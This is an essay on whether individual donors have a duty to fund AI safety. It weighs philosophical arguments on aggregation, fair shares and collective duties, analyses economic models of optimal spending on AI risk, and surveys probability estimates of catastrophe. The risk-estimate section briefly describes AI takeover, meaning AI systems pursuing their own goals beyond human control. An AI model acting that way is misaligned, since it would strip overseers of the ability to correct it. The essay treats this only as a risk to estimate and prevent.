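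Francis uses the lottery to defend the small claims. We ought to save the New Yorkers, so their claims must be relevant to Ted's. But the strength of one New Yorker's claim shouldn't depend on whether her neighbours will share her fate. So her claim must still be relevant if there is instead a one-in-10,000 chance that all eight million will die together. Francis concludes that we should remove that risk rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. By the same reasoning, our donor should choose the AI safety project over the patient.

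Curran considers a similar proposal, which decides whether claims are relevant before discounting them for improbability. She objects that it would forbid a convenient new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, because a plane might fall on him. Francis's theory avoids this by treating a small risk of death as serious enough to weigh against a certain death, but too slight to stop us counting lesser harms. The islander's tiny risk therefore doesn't make the passengers' claims to a shorter flight irrelevant.

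Francis's theory implies that we should prevent migraines in enough Texans rather than the death of one randomly chosen Californian. Francis defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. A rough calculation from their share of the world economy suggests that the pollution from making them could kill between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we ought to stop making them. This defence may not satisfy people who reject adding up harms across people because they want deaths to outweigh any number of headaches. Curran recognises that her own verdict would count against many ordinary precautions against natural disasters. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can both support saving the man on the track and let us attend to catastrophic risks.

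Curran's test also gives different results depending on whether we judge each gift alone or all the gifts together. If ten million donors each gave $5,000, and every gift had the same effect, they would spend $50 billion and lower everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point. Many people would say that you may refuse to run a 1% risk of death to save a stranger, so claims of that size could well be relevant. Together, those claims would amount to 80 million expected lives, compared with the ten million patients the same money could save. Someone who accepts partial aggregation could therefore approve of the whole effort while condemning each gift that funds it.

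## Does the duty remain when others could pay?

If ten million people could each pay to make AI safer, any one of them may ask why the money should come from her. Singer answered that only what the others actually do matters, and in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* he called the view that numbers lessen a duty "an ideal excuse for inactivity". A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a pond must wade in even if other people are standing around watching, but she has nothing left to do if one of them is already carrying the child to the bank. A donor often can't tell whether the others are only watching or already doing what is needed.

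### Fair shares

Singer rejected the argument that if £5 from everyone would be enough, a donor need give only £5. About 80 million gifts of £5 would have covered what the refugees still needed, but most of the people needed to give them were not going to.

Liam Murphy disagrees in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He thinks the real problem with utilitarianism is that its demands are unfair, since people who do their part have to make up for people who don't. Noggle quotes his remedy, the "compliance condition", under which a duty to help others must not demand more of someone because she expects others to do less. Suppose a thousand equally rich people ought to fund a $1 million project. Each owes $1,000. If 999 refuse, the last one still owes only $1,000, even if she could easily afford more.

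In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Keith Horton (2011) tests Murphy's condition on a case with two drowning children. Jane and John could each save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Under the condition, Jane may save one child and leave the other to drown. Murphy accepts this result, but Horton finds it highly counter-intuitive, as will most people who accept a duty to save the child in the pond case.

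Horton still thinks Jane has a complaint. Murphy had argued that a principle like Singer's isn't unfair in the ordinary sense, because it makes the same demand of everybody. Horton answers with the example of a prisoner who does a month of extra work in return for extra rations, and then hears from the warden that he must do another month to get them. The warden can't defend himself by pointing out that he cheats all the prisoners equally. Likewise, making Jane do John's share is unfair even if the rule would treat John just as harshly. The unfairness is slight when the second rescue is a very small burden on Jane, and a child's life easily outweighs it, but it might be decisive if the burden were very large.

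Horton's view is more convincing than Murphy's. A donor who has paid her $1,000 can't refuse another $50 just because 999 other people gave nothing, but she has a much stronger objection to a request for another $20,000. So the fair-share argument strengthens the argument from cost and may let her stop giving sooner, but it doesn't excuse someone who has given nothing.

A fair share of the cost of AI safety is also hard to calculate, because Murphy's method requires a list of everyone who ought to contribute. If the list includes the companies that build AI systems, an ordinary donor's share may be tiny.

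### Can a crowd have a duty?

Perhaps the duty belongs to all the potential donors together. Suppose two donors each have $500,000. A new AI safety institute needs $1 million to open and would then save 1,000 lives in expectation, but half that sum would achieve nothing. Either donor could instead spend her $500,000 on malaria nets and save about 100 people.

| | Second donor funds the institute | Second donor buys nets |
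|---|---|---|
| **First donor funds the institute** | 1,000 lives | 100 lives |
| **First donor buys nets** | 100 lives | 200 lives |

If both buy nets, each has done the best she could given what the other did, because switching alone would have cut the total from 200 to 100. But together they could have saved 1,000. In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) discusses a similar case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard and argues that the two together ought to have made the better choice, even though neither could have improved the outcome alone.

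Dietz concludes that a person has a reason to do her part in a shared duty only when the others will do theirs. If two friends ought to paint a house together and one drops out, there is no point in the other mixing the paint. Likewise, if the first donor funds the institute while the second buys nets, the first wastes $500,000. Even when the others will do their part, a more urgent reason, such as saving her own child, may outweigh a person's reason to do hers.

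The group's reason may also do nothing to strengthen the case for an individual gift. If the institute can't open without the first donor's money, she already has a reason of her own to give, and Dietz thinks that adding the group's reason would count the same 1,000 lives twice. If the institute will open anyway, those lives will be saved whatever she does, so they give her no reason to choose one option over another. Dietz infers that our general collective reasons to do good never change what an individual ought to do, at least when the others would agree to whatever she chooses. Magnus Jedenheim objects that Dietz's principle has counterintuitive implications of its own. But if Dietz is right, a fundraiser who says that we must all act together still has to show what the individual donor's gift will do.

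Schroeder uses group duties differently, to explain why helping others seems compulsory yet leaves us so much choice. If the imperfect duty to help belongs to a group, the group has to act, but its members can have some freedom about who does what.

Stephanie Collins would say that this depends on the kind of group. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), she argues that the only groups that can have duties are *collectives*, which have a procedure for making decisions together. States and companies are collectives. People who share a goal but have no such procedure are a coalition, which may describe effective altruists. Any other set of people, such as everyone who could afford to pay for AI safety, is a combination. Coalitions and combinations have no duties, but their members can have duties to respond to one another. *Beyond individualism* (Collins 2019) includes among these a duty to signal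 willingness to coordinate when people could do more good together than separately. In the example, the first donor should therefore telephone the second before buying any nets.

Collins holds that members of a collective have a duty to use their roles to help it do what it ought to do. On this view, if a rich state ought to pay for AI safety, its citizens ought to press it to do so. Singer doubted that private gifts let the government escape its responsibility, which some people gave as a reason not to donate. He thought it more plausible that a government that sees no private giving will assume its citizens aren't interested. He also thought that anyone who withholds a gift for this reason has to show that doing so will lead the government to act. He sympathised with people who thought campaigning was more important than giving, but a donor can write to a politician and still have $1,000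 to give.

### When a gift changes nothing

Whatever other people ought to do, their behaviour affects what a gift achieves. Budolfson and Spears analyse the effect of a donation as the product of three quantities:

good done per extra dollar donated = good per unit of activity × activity per dollar of budget × change in budget per dollar donated.

If any one of these is zero, the gift does no good. Budolfson and Spears call this the hidden zero problem, because even a top-ranked charity can have a zero. For example, an institute's mathematicians may do superb work, but if it can't find anyone else to hire, extra money produces no extra activity, so the second quantity is zero. If a foundation will bring the institute's budget up to the same total whatever anyone else gives, the third quantity is zero.

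Another worry is that organisations grow in steps. If the institute needs $150,000 to employ one more researcher for a year, most gifts of $1,000 will not bring the total up to a full salary, so it can look as though most donors achieve nothing.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, answers a similar worry about buying chicken. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so one customer in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more, and the other 24 have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises and kills. A customer who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, or one chicken in expectation. By the same reasoning, a $1,000 gift has a 1 in 150 chance of paying for a year of research. In expectation it buys about a day and a half of work, just as it would if the institute could hire people by the hour.

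Kagan admits that this calculation doesn't cover every case. He imagines a thousand people who each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. If no single switch changes how much pain the victim feels, nobody risks flipping the one that makes it worse, so Kagan looks for a different argument. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, replies that in some such cases an act has no chance of making a difference. She also doubts that we can explain why anyone should do her part unless we can show that her act isn't superfluous. She proposes that an act can *help* to bring about an outcome without making a difference to whether it happens. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this proposal fails by Nefsky's own standards.

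Donors can mostly ignore that dispute because each dollar, unlike the current in the machine, appears in the institute's accounts and counts towards the next salary.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, raises an objection that affects donors more, which is that the expected effect of one act need not equal the average effect of all such acts. The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes a version in which a shopper who learns about the buffers in a supply chain can be confident that her purchase is far from the point where it would matter. Kagan's 1 in 25 chance is right only for a shopper who has no such information.

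Donors can sometimes find out whether their gift will make a difference. If the institute has raised $149,500 towards a salary, the next $1,000 secures a researcher. If it has raised $20,000, the deadline is tomorrow, and it will cancel the post if it falls short, the next $1,000 is almost certain to pay for nothing. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue more generally that the usual methods of assessing charities rely on an assumption about how benefits vary with scale, and that this assumption is false in many contexts. Steps matter most for a project that either happens or doesn't. They matter less for an organisation that expects to last, because it can keep the $20,000 and hire someone next year.

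### A gift that frees a foundation's money

Large funders complicate a donor's decision more than steps do. Suppose project A saves an expected ten lives per $1,000 and still needs $100,000. A foundation is also considering A, and its next-best project, B, saves six lives per $1,000. The effect of a donor giving $1,000 to A depends on the foundation's policy.

| Foundation's policy | Change in A's budget | Change in B's budget | Lives saved by the gift |
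|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A a fixed sum that leaves a gap | +$1,000 | None | 10 |
| Fills whatever gap A has left and spends the rest on B | None | +$1,000 | 6 |
| Fills the gap and leaves the rest in the bank for good | None | None | 0 |
| Adds $1,000 to A for each $1,000 from other donors, at B's expense | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | 14 |

A third charity, C, saves seven lives per $1,000 and has no large funder. If the donor is sure that the foundation will give A a fixed sum, she should choose A. But if she thinks there is an 80% chance that the foundation will fill A's funding gap and spend the rest on B, her gift to A saves 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 lives in expectation. C is then slightly better, even though A itself saves ten lives per $1,000.

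In the second row, the gift still saves six lives. The donor has in effect paid for B, even if she has never heard of it. The foundation's wealth therefore doesn't excuse her buying a coat instead, but a fundraiser can no longer tell her that A depends on her gift. She has a reason to keep the money only in the third row, and even then she could give it to C.

Foundations also change their policies. According to a note on GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, dropped that post's approach a year later. It began setting a budget for GiveWell's recommended charities that did not depend on how much money they still needed. Small donors then had less reason to fear that their gifts would replace the foundation's.

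Donors can also misjudge what others will give. If 200 donors each give $1,000 to the same appeal at the same time, a project that needed $100,000 receives twice that. Singer saw that his principle could lead to this kind of waste, but only when people are wrong about what others are giving. The opposite mistake is worse, because a project can close while a foundation waits for small donors to show their support and the small donors wait for the foundation. The risk of either mistake is a good reason to ask the project what it expects from others before giving.

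### Who pays for AI safety now?

AI safety has depended on a small group of rich private donors from the beginning, as Campos and Schiff describe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of the field's first organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. The institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Its lead donor, the investor Peter Thiel, met the founders of the AI company DeepMind through Yudkowsky and became their first investor, so he was soon funding both work on AI safety and the development of more capable AI.

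The sums are now much larger. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November), which advises Good Ventures on its grants, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held shares in the company worth about $130 billion in October 2025. It announced that it would initially commit $25 billion, divided between health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the dangers of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that the company's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

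Governments pay for some of this research too. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend.

Much of this wealth isn't available yet, so a donor's $1,000 may still be needed. A pledge of company shares with no date attached can't pay a researcher's salary in January. Large funders also need staff to judge applications, and good projects can run out of money while waiting for a decision. A small gift that keeps a researcher working for two months could therefore do more now than after the pledged money arrives.

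The future money also makes a gift less valuable if it only frees the foundation's money for other projects, because the foundation moves down its list as it spends more. Suppose its next-best project saves two lives per $1,000 instead of six. A donor whose gift to project A frees the foundation's money now saves two lives per $1,000, so charity C, at seven, is better by a wide margin.

She will do best with projects that large funders can't or won't support. Some are too small to be worth a foundation's time. Others are political, and American law forbids charitable foundations to back candidates in elections. The OpenAI Foundation's money and the Anthropic founders' money both come from shares that gain value when those companies do well, so a group that campaigns against the companies may refuse the money to stay independent, or may not be offered it. Tsimerman's institute would have to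 make a different case, since mathematics for AI safety is the kind of research that a large funder might support. A fundraiser who says it would be wrong not to give the institute $1,000 has to explain why these funders won't provide the money.

### Do developers owe more than bystanders?

Under the general duty to prevent harm, everyone at the pond is a passer-by, but AI companies help create the danger that AI safety projects try to reduce. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares them to a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström points out that the driver at least asked, while companies release powerful models without asking the eight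 billion people they may endanger.

He wants democratic consent from voters who understand the risk, but not a veto for everyone, because that would stop almost any large engineering project. Until there is such consent, he argues, the burden of proof is on developers to show before each release that the risk is small. He is also wary of a fixed risk limit for each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development as a whole. If companies accepted that risk for *each* release, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them.

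If Häggström is right, developers owe more than donors do. Someone who pushed a child into the pond must get the child out even if that takes a much greater sacrifice than muddy clothes, and having already done his fair share of rescuing doesn't excuse him. His duty is to avoid killing the child, which is much stricter than a passer-by's duty to help.

Companies often reply that if they stopped, a less careful rival would build the same systems. This resembles the donor's worry that someone else would have paid, but such reasoning is a weaker excuse for doing harm than for failing to help. Dietz discusses a firing squad in which two people shoot the same victim and neither shot makes him die any sooner. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but both act seriously wrongly, which Dietz explains by saying that together they have a strong reason not to kill him. In contrast,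 a donor who holds back because a foundation will certainly pay has harmed nobody. A company might still argue that staying in the race makes everyone safer, for instance because it does safety research that its rivals wouldn't do. That would be a real defence, but on Häggström's view the company has to provide the evidence.

Several proposals would quantify this stricter duty, and Gan (2026) cites two in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

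OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it applied only to the computing power the company had already secured. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been just over 1% of it after four years. OpenAI doesn't appear to have delivered even that. The team meant to receive the computing power lost both its leaders in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, said the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

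Gan also asks where a company should get extra computing power for safety. It can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time before those models arrive. At least 73% of one leading company's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. With those figures, customers in Gan's model lose less service if the computing power comes from capability research. The model starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, so its results are not forecasts. But they suggest that a company could do more safety work by slowing capability research, without most of the loss falling on its customers.

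The companies' most recent promises don't specify how much they will spend on safety. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under that month's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. These steps could make the companies' conduct easier to check, but a company could take all of them and still spend far less than a third of its research budget on safety. Governments have their own duty because they can require companies to act, while donors can only ask. A state that relies on voluntary promises and does nothing when a company breaks one leaves its citizens exposed to a risk it could reduce.

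None of this releases the bystander altogether. If the man who pushed the child into the pond refuses to wade in, a passer-by still has to, as long as the rescue requires little sacrifice. When the sacrifice is large, she can fairly complain that she has to make it because of someone else's wrongdoing, and that is a stronger complaint than Jane had against John, who merely failed to help.

A donor also has to check whether her gift adds anything when it pays for something a company already owes. Suppose she gives $1,000 towards safety tests that a developer would otherwise have had to buy. The tests happen either way, so her gift frees $1,000 of the developer's money, just as a gift to project A freed the foundation's. The foundation would have spent the freed money on B, which saves lives, but the developer may well spend it on making its next model more powerful.

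## Would society be right to spend much more on AI safety?

A fundraiser who can't show what one gift would achieve may instead argue that the next $1,000 should go to AI safety because society spends far too little on preventing an AI catastrophe. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to estimate the right total with the methods governments use for road safety and disease.

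Jones compares AI risk to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and many AI researchers think the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right response to the pandemic, but the comparison suggests that spending a very large sum on AI safety would not be absurd.

### Jones's model

In the model, a person with a fixed income decides how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. She chooses the split that maximises

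value of consumption now + (1 − risk of extinction) × value of the rest of her life.

Everyone is alike, so her choice stands for the whole society's. The answer depends mainly on five numbers.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | Half | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would remove | Half | 0–99% |
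| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

At baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, so no amount of money could lower it below 0.5%. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of that part, lowering the risk to 0.625%.

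US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base this figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 10,000, together they spend $10 million and save one life on average.

With these numbers, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. The baseline is purely selfish, and giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the best share to 29.5%. Making the money more effective can lower total spending, because society gets most of the available safety sooner. If a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of half,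 the best share would be 12.5%.

Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing each of the five numbers at random from its range. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

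### When the right amount is nothing

A third of the runs ended at zero because even the first dollar cost more than it was worth. To find out when this happens, Jones first works out what it would be worth to remove all the risk that money can remove. A typical 40-year-old American has about 40 years left, and will have 30 left when the danger arrives in ten years. Jones values those 30 years, after discounting, at roughly 120 times a year's consumption. Money can remove half of a 1% risk, so removing it all is worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. This is her willingness to pay. The best amount to spend is then zero if

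effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, the left side would be 0.6. Each dollar would buy sixty cents' worth of safety, and society should keep its money.

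A small difference in how effective spending is can change the right amount from zero to a very large sum. If spending a year's GDP would remove 15% of the removable risk, the right amount is zero, but at 20% it is 7.2% of GDP every year. Nobody has measured this effectiveness, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell 15% from 20%. The simulations don't settle the matter either, because they draw effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99%, a range Jones chose. The 65.1% figure therefore depends on the chosen ranges and is not the probability that society ought to spend the money.

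Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would also cost four times as much as it is worth. The spending adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American. In return, each American's risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

The mistake seems to lie in the "years" term of the condition. The model counts ten years of effects but only one year of costs. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years does about ten times as much as spending it for one year, but it also costs ten times as much, so the ten should cancel out. Without the ten, the baseline is 0.3 instead of 3, and the right amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero.

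Jones's conclusion can still hold after this correction if the risk is higher. The best share to spend depends on the risk multiplied by the value of a life, so a risk ten times as large would exactly offset the correction.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best yearly share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best yearly share, counting all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
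| 5% | About 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | About 40% | 15.8% |

The case for spending a large part of GDP on AI safety holds only if the risk from AI is several per cent and the money reduces that risk as effectively as Jones assumes.

### How high is the risk?

Estimates of the risk from AI range from almost nothing to near certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects many of them, partly from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds an estimate Paul Christiano made in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

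| Source of the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | AI catastrophe | Below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests | AI catastrophe | 0.38% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100, AI's share | About 3% |
| Survey of over 2,500 AI researchers, published in 2024 | Extinction or a similar disaster | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
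| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential within a century | 10% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI catastrophe | 10–25% |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | About 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI catastrophe | 50% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | AI catastrophe | Above 95% |

Christiano's estimate stands out for its short timeframe. In a lecture reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals when people can no longer stop them. He thinks it reasonably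 likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not kill everyone, so his 10% can't simply replace the 1% in Jones's model.

None of these estimates comes from counting past catastrophes, and the methods behind them have known faults. Metaculus forecasters have little reason to predict extinction, since they could not receive points for being right. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2025) lists several biases that could distort the survey of researchers. It also quotes a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Still, someone who gives some weight to all these estimates will probably arrive at a risk of several per cent. The risk would be below 1% only if the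 superforecasters and LeCun were much more reliable than everyone else.

A high estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily make safety research a better use of money. Jones assumes that money can remove half the risk however large it is, but someone who expects almost certain disaster may also think that research has little chance of preventing it. The danger could also arrive before new researchers finish their training. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano proposed that developers stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security against theft. That would take months and require the companies' agreement, which a donation to a mathematics institute would do nothing to secure.

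Two people can also agree on the total risk and disagree about where it comes from. Growiec and Prettner split it into four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), that its goals then conflict with ours (*p*₃), and that, if they don't at first, they come to later and the AI can't be corrected (*p*₄). The risk of catastrophe is

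*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the total is about 19%. The total is similar, about 20%, if such AI is certain to arrive and has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of bad goals if it does, and a 50% chance of going wrong later. A donor who thinks a takeover is the easiest step to prevent might support laws that keep people in charge of important decisions. A donor who thinks a takeover is inevitable would do better to fund research on the AI's goals.

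### What is it worth to remove the risk?

Growiec and Prettner model a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and discounts the future by 3% a year. They assume that advanced AI could make the economy grow by 30% a year. If the AI might kill everyone as soon as it took over, the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.28%.

That limit depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. If doubling our consumption always makes life better by the same amount, however rich we already are, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction in return for such rapid growth. The 0.28% figure assumes a ceiling on how good wealth can make life. People in rich countries are already fairly close to that ceiling, so further growth would benefit them too little to justify a larger risk. Growiec and Prettner think most studies of individual behaviour support the second assumption, but they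 admit that nobody knows whether we can infer how a whole species should treat extinction from choices about personal income.

They then suppose that nobody can halt AI development, and ask what the planner would pay to make it safe. Even on the assumption more favourable to risk-taking, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, for ever. They are mistaken, however, in adding that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on LeCun's very low estimate. Their calculation starts after an AI takeover and assumes about a 2% risk from then on, whereas LeCun's estimate is so low partly because he thinks a takeover is very unlikely. The risk they use is about 200 times the one in their own table.

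A more basic limitation is that the planner in the model is paying to remove the risk completely and with certainty. The model doesn't include how much safety a given sum of money produces, so 87.5% is the most it would be worth paying for that result, not an estimate of how much to spend on research that might fail.

Shulman and Thornley make a much more modest case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They consider a package of US government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting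 by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. They chose cautious values throughout, and their best guess is that the package would lower the chance by 0.5 percentage points.

They deliberately leave out future generations. Counting them would be as demanding for a government as for a donor. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what the extra safety is worth to them, so a democratic government can follow it.

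This is the strongest of the arguments for more public spending, because it needs neither explosive growth nor future people. But of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They can defend the pandemic measures by pointing to outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, which have occurred roughly once a century, but AI has no such record. They defend their estimate that the whole package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand.

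The AI measures could be worth funding even if they reduced the risk by far less. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by about one in 65,000. That seems a reasonable bet for a government that can choose among many projects. But this argument supports spending only about $1 billion a year, while 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, thinks the United States underspends, but their figures for AI differ by a factor of hundreds.

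### Paying with computing power

Lashkari doubts that society can buy safety separately from AI development, since most proposals for making AI safer also affect how fast it advances. Gan models safety and development together. In the model, an AI company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI better than the top human experts.

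Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months, or about two months' worth. If capability research keeps its half, the safety share can then rise from 5% to nearly 15%. Doing more of the safety work early helps, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks. With good timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from the scenario's 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting chance is lower.

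If the extra computing power comes from capability research instead, better models arrive later, and customers also wait longer for the computing power that capability research frees up when it finishes. Gan finds that if customers would get more than 63.5% of all computing power once that research finishes, the delay hurts them so much that taking the extra safety computing from them straight away does less harm. If they would get less, taking it from capability research does less harm. The threshold rises if the regulator allows customers to lose more, because each further cut in their computing power hurts them more than the last.

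Like Jones, Gan had to assume how well safety research works, though losing two months of AI services sounds like a much smaller sacrifice than Jones's 15.8% of GDP. Gan uses a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that careful development could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Someone who thinks a year's pause would achieve little should expect a much smaller benefit from the extra computing power. Even if Gan's numbers are right, a donor can't buy this kind of safety, because only the company, or a government that can compel it, can move the company's computing power.

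### From underspending to a duty

In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) concludes from Jones's paper that AI safety has less than a thousandth of the money it should have. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.

The gap between actual and ideal spending is so wide because the benefit of each further dollar falls slowly as spending rises, not because the next dollar does a thousand times as much good as it costs. In Jones's baseline, even before the correction, the first dollar buys only about three dollars' worth of safety. The gap alone is therefore not a reason to fund just any project in the field.

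Three dollars is also an average for the whole field. In Jones's model every dollar lowers the risk at least a little and no project makes things worse, but real projects differ. Suppose ten AI safety projects each need $100 million. One would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and the other nine would achieve nothing. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, a reduction of that size is worth about $65 billion to Americans, so a government that couldn't tell the projects apart should pay $1 billion to fund all ten. But if a donor learns that a project is one of the nine, the field's lack of money gives her no reason to support it. If she can't tell them apart, she has the same reason to fund any of them, so she has no duty to fund a particular one because it asked her.

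Conversely, funders in a field with plenty of money may still have turned down an excellent project, and a donor could have a duty to fund it even though society as a whole is spending enough.

These models value a life at $10 million, which reflects what Americans will pay for their own safety, and Americans are rich. Health charities in poor countries can save a life for about $5,000. A project can therefore be well worth the money to American taxpayers and still be a poor choice for a donor who cares about everyone equally.

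The two standards are far apart. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI would just pass the US government's test if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by one in 65,000. It would then save about 77,000 lives worldwide in expectation, at roughly $130,000 each. Health charities might save two million people with the same money, if they could spend it all at $5,000 a life. To match them, the AI spending would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 2,500.

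| Test for spending $10 billion on AI safety | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|
| Worth the cost to Americans, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures | 1 in 65,000 |
| Saves as many lives as health charities at $5,000 each | 1 in 2,500 |

AI safety spending might well clear the higher bar. If the risk is 10%, the spending would need to remove only one part in 250 of it. Health charities would also run short of opportunities to save a life for $5,000 long before they had spent Jones's trillions, so the comparison with them weakens the case for a single gift much more than the case for a national budget. But a fundraiser who relies on the $10 million figure has shown only that AI safety could clear the lower bar.

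Jones's argument also loses its appeal to self-interest when one person acts alone, because everyone in the model benefits from everyone else's spending. If an American gives $1,000 and it buys $3,000 worth of safety for the country, her own share of the benefit is about a thousandth of a cent. Her reason for giving has to be concern for other people, and that concern has to include the people who will die of malaria without her help.

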